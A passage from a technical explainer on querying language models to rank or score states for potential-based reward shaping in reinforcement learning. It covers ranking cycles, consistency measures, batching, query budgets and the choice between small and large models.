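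If two neighbouring states swap places in the ranking, the agent gets a misleading reward for moving between them, but shaping still guides it from early stages to late ones. However, the result assumes that errors on different pairs are independent. If the model misreads a state's caption, it may misjudge every pair that includes that state, and the state can end up far from its true place.

More fundamentally, the model's answers may not come from a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks, including which of two US cities has the larger population. Suppose C beats B in 70 per cent of answers and B beats A in 80 per cent. If the answers came from one ranking plus independent noise, C would beat A at least 80 per cent of the time. In nearly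 every case, the models violated this rule more than any such noise could explain, even when the wording and the order of presentation stayed the same.

A mixture of several orders often predicted the answers better than a single order. For city populations, the two Gemma models needed only one order, while OLMo 3 7B needed about five. Task progress, like population, usually has a right answer, so a good model may well have only one order. But a vague prompt could lead to several. Suppose a model judges progress by the items collected in a third of its answers, by the doors opened in another third, and by the distance to the goal in the rest. These measures might rank three states as X, Y, Z, as Y, Z, X and as Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each in two thirds of the answers, and repeating the queries only confirms the cycle. Telling the model which measure to use removes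 the problem without extra queries.

Cycles are easy to count, and *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2026) uses the count in a coefficient of consistency, 1 − (number of cycles of three)/(largest possible number). The coefficient is 1 when there are no cycles. Ten states have 45 pairs and at most 40 cycles of three, so four cycles give a coefficient of 0.9. Random answers would give about 0.25.

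For larger sets, the program can estimate the coefficient from a random sample of pairs, using only the triples whose three pairs are all in the sample. With 100 states, sampling a fifth of the pairs takes 990 calls and gives about 1,300 complete triples. The program can't use the answers from an efficient sorting algorithm for this estimate, because the algorithm skips the comparisons that could reveal a cycle.

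A model could give a perfectly consistent order in one run and a different one in the next, so a high coefficient doesn't show that a ranking is repeatable. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also compare rankings from separate runs. When models ranked people for housing support and emergency care, Llama produced the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable between runs. A designer should repeat at least a small ranking from scratch before paying for a large one.

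One way to deal with repeated errors is to use the extra votes on different questions. *Access Paths for Efficient Ordering with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this in a version of quicksort, an algorithm that picks one item as a pivot and divides the others into those below and above it. If an item seems to be below the pivot, the program also compares it with a few items that seem to be above the pivot, and it should lose to those too. These comparisons can outvote a wrong answer about the pivot, even if the model would give that answer every time.

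### Batches and longer prompts

Sending several prompts at the same time saves time but not tokens. *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (Wisznia, Bolaños and colleagues, 2025) shows that it also changes which sorting algorithm is best. The task was to find the ten most relevant of 100 documents. Heapsort needed the fewest comparisons, but each one depends on the result of the last. Quicksort compares many items with the same pivot, so the program can send those comparisons together. Sending two comparisons per batch instead of one cut quicksort's rounds of calls by about 45 per cent. With batches of 128 on an A100, quicksort ran 5.5 times as fast as heapsort and ranked the documents about equally well.

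A potential usually requires a full ranking rather than just the top ten, but quicksort should keep its advantage because its comparisons are independent in the same way. Direct scores are even easier to collect in parallel because no question depends on another.

Putting m states into one prompt reduces the number of calls from N·k to N·k/m, or from 500 to 50 for m = 10. It also saves tokens, because the states share the instructions. If the instructions take 150 tokens and each caption takes 30, scoring ten states separately takes 1,800 input tokens, and scoring them together takes 450.

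The model can also sort the states listed in a prompt instead of scoring them. Zhao, Chen and colleagues have it sort groups of m items, then merge the sorted groups by showing it the next m/2 items from each of two groups. For 100 states and m = 10, this takes at most about 90 calls, compared with 660 for one round of sorting by pairs. *ListK* (Shin, Chang and Nargesian, 2026) combined partial rankings of this kind and halved the waiting time of earlier methods, with almost no loss of accuracy.

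Fewer calls don't always mean fewer tokens, because the same caption appears in several lists. In *Likert or Not* (2025), ranking documents in lists used about 3.4 times as many tokens as scoring them one by one. Zhao, Chen and colleagues found that the most accurate method depended on the dataset, and that scoring items separately, which researchers often criticise as inaccurate, sometimes did well.

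For a potential, the main risk of a shared prompt is that a state's score depends on the other states in the list. A half-finished state may get 0.8 among early states and 0.3 among late ones. To keep the scale steady, the designer can include the start and the goal in every prompt as reference points. The program should also shuffle the states between repeats, so that each appears with different states and in a different position. If a few test states still score differently in a batch of ten than they do alone, smaller batches are safer.

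### Where to spend the next query

When a budget allows more queries, the program can ask about new states, repeat old questions or switch to a stronger model.

New states are the best use of queries while the agent still often meets captions without a score. The program can record the share of steps in which this happens. Once that share nears zero, scoring more captions hardly affects training, unless splitting a large group would give the agent guidance where it gets stuck. For a potential network, the equivalent sign is that more data no longer raises accuracy on held-out pairs. In Müller and Kudenko's tests, using more than ten labels per batch made little difference, so about 2,500 labels per run would probably have been enough.

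Asking the model to score a state again is useful when its answers vary and the state matters. One simple rule is to multiply the share of recent steps that the agent spends in each state by the standard error of that state's score, and to ask next about the state with the highest product. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the agent spends 30 per cent of its steps in B, which has five scores, the product is 0.3 × 0.045 = 0.013. If it spends 2 per cent in C, which has one score, the product is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, so the next query should be about B.

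The rule would choose B, even though the agent has only just begun to reach C and a bad score there could slow its progress. Every state should therefore get a few answers before the rule applies. For pairs, another query is more useful after a 3–2 vote than after a 30–30 vote, because 60 evenly split answers already show that the model can't separate the two states.

How much such selection would save is an open question, which both the ONI team and Müller and Kudenko leave to future work.

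Repeating a query stops helping when the answers are unanimous. If those answers are wrong and clearer wording doesn't correct them, the remaining option is a stronger model.

A stronger model can be cheaper even if each call costs much more. In Lin and colleagues' tests on the grid with two locked doors, Mixtral ranked 60 per cent of pairs correctly and GPT-4 ranked 99 per cent. By Gu and Xu's formula, sorting 100 states at these accuracies would take about 28,500 comparisons with Mixtral and 830 with GPT-4. GPT-4 would therefore be cheaper unless its calls cost more than 34 times as much. This comparison favours Mixtral because it assumes that all of Mixtral's errors vary from query to query.

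A compromise is to ask a small model about each pair in both orders and send only the contradictory cases to a large one. If the small model contradicts itself on a quarter of the 4,950 pairs, the large model judges only about 1,240. However, pairs that the small model gets wrong in both orders are never sent to the large model. A table of 100 states takes only a few hundred direct scores, so there is little reason to use a small model, and the designer can use the strongest one available from the start. Small models make more sense for systems such as ONI, which need hundreds of thousands of labels.

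### Asking mostly before training

A designer can combine filling the cache in advance with querying the model during training. In *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026) ask the model most of their structural questions before training and query it again only when the agent seems to need help.

Before training, the model suggests subgoals and short sequences of actions, which the program stores in a memory graph. During training, the program adds the agent's own successful attempts to the graph. It also computes a utility, which measures how closely the agent's current behaviour matches the stored sequences. If the utility stays near zero for several episodes in a row, the memory offers no useful guidance, so the program queries the model again.

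Their longer paper, *MIRA* (2026), counts the queries on a grid with a key, a door and distracting objects. Its method used about 30 per run, seven before training and around 20 during it. LLM4Teach, in which the language model acts as a teacher throughout training, used more than 500. It learned faster at the start but reached a similar final return. The reward-shaping method of Bhambri and colleagues used over 50, because it needs a new plan for every layout, and ended with a lower return.

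In another test, on a grid with a key and a door, agents started with the same memory and could make 0, 10 or 20 queries during training. Agents that made no further queries still did notably better than ordinary PPO. Ten queries improved learning substantially, and twenty made it faster still. These results come from only four runs per setting, but they suggest that a few well-timed queries can help a lot.

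The choice of model mattered too. When Nourzad and Joe-Wong built the memory with Gemma 3 27B, the agent did poorly because the model's advice was to check the door after every pickup. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the best final results. The better model is easy to afford with a budget of 30 queries.

Their method is not potential-based. It leaves the reward alone and changes the advantage, which is PPO's estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state:

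new advantage = η · advantage + ξ · utility

During training, the weight η rises to 1 and ξ falls to 0, so the agent eventually learns from the task's own reward alone. Until ξ reaches 0, policy invariance does not apply and a poor suggestion can mislead the agent.

The timing of the queries, however, would work equally well for a potential. The program could score all known abstract states before training, then query the model again only if the agent goes several episodes without reaching a higher potential or meets many captions that have no score. At five answers per state, scoring 100 states before training would take 500 calls, and scoring 20 more during training would bring the total to 600.
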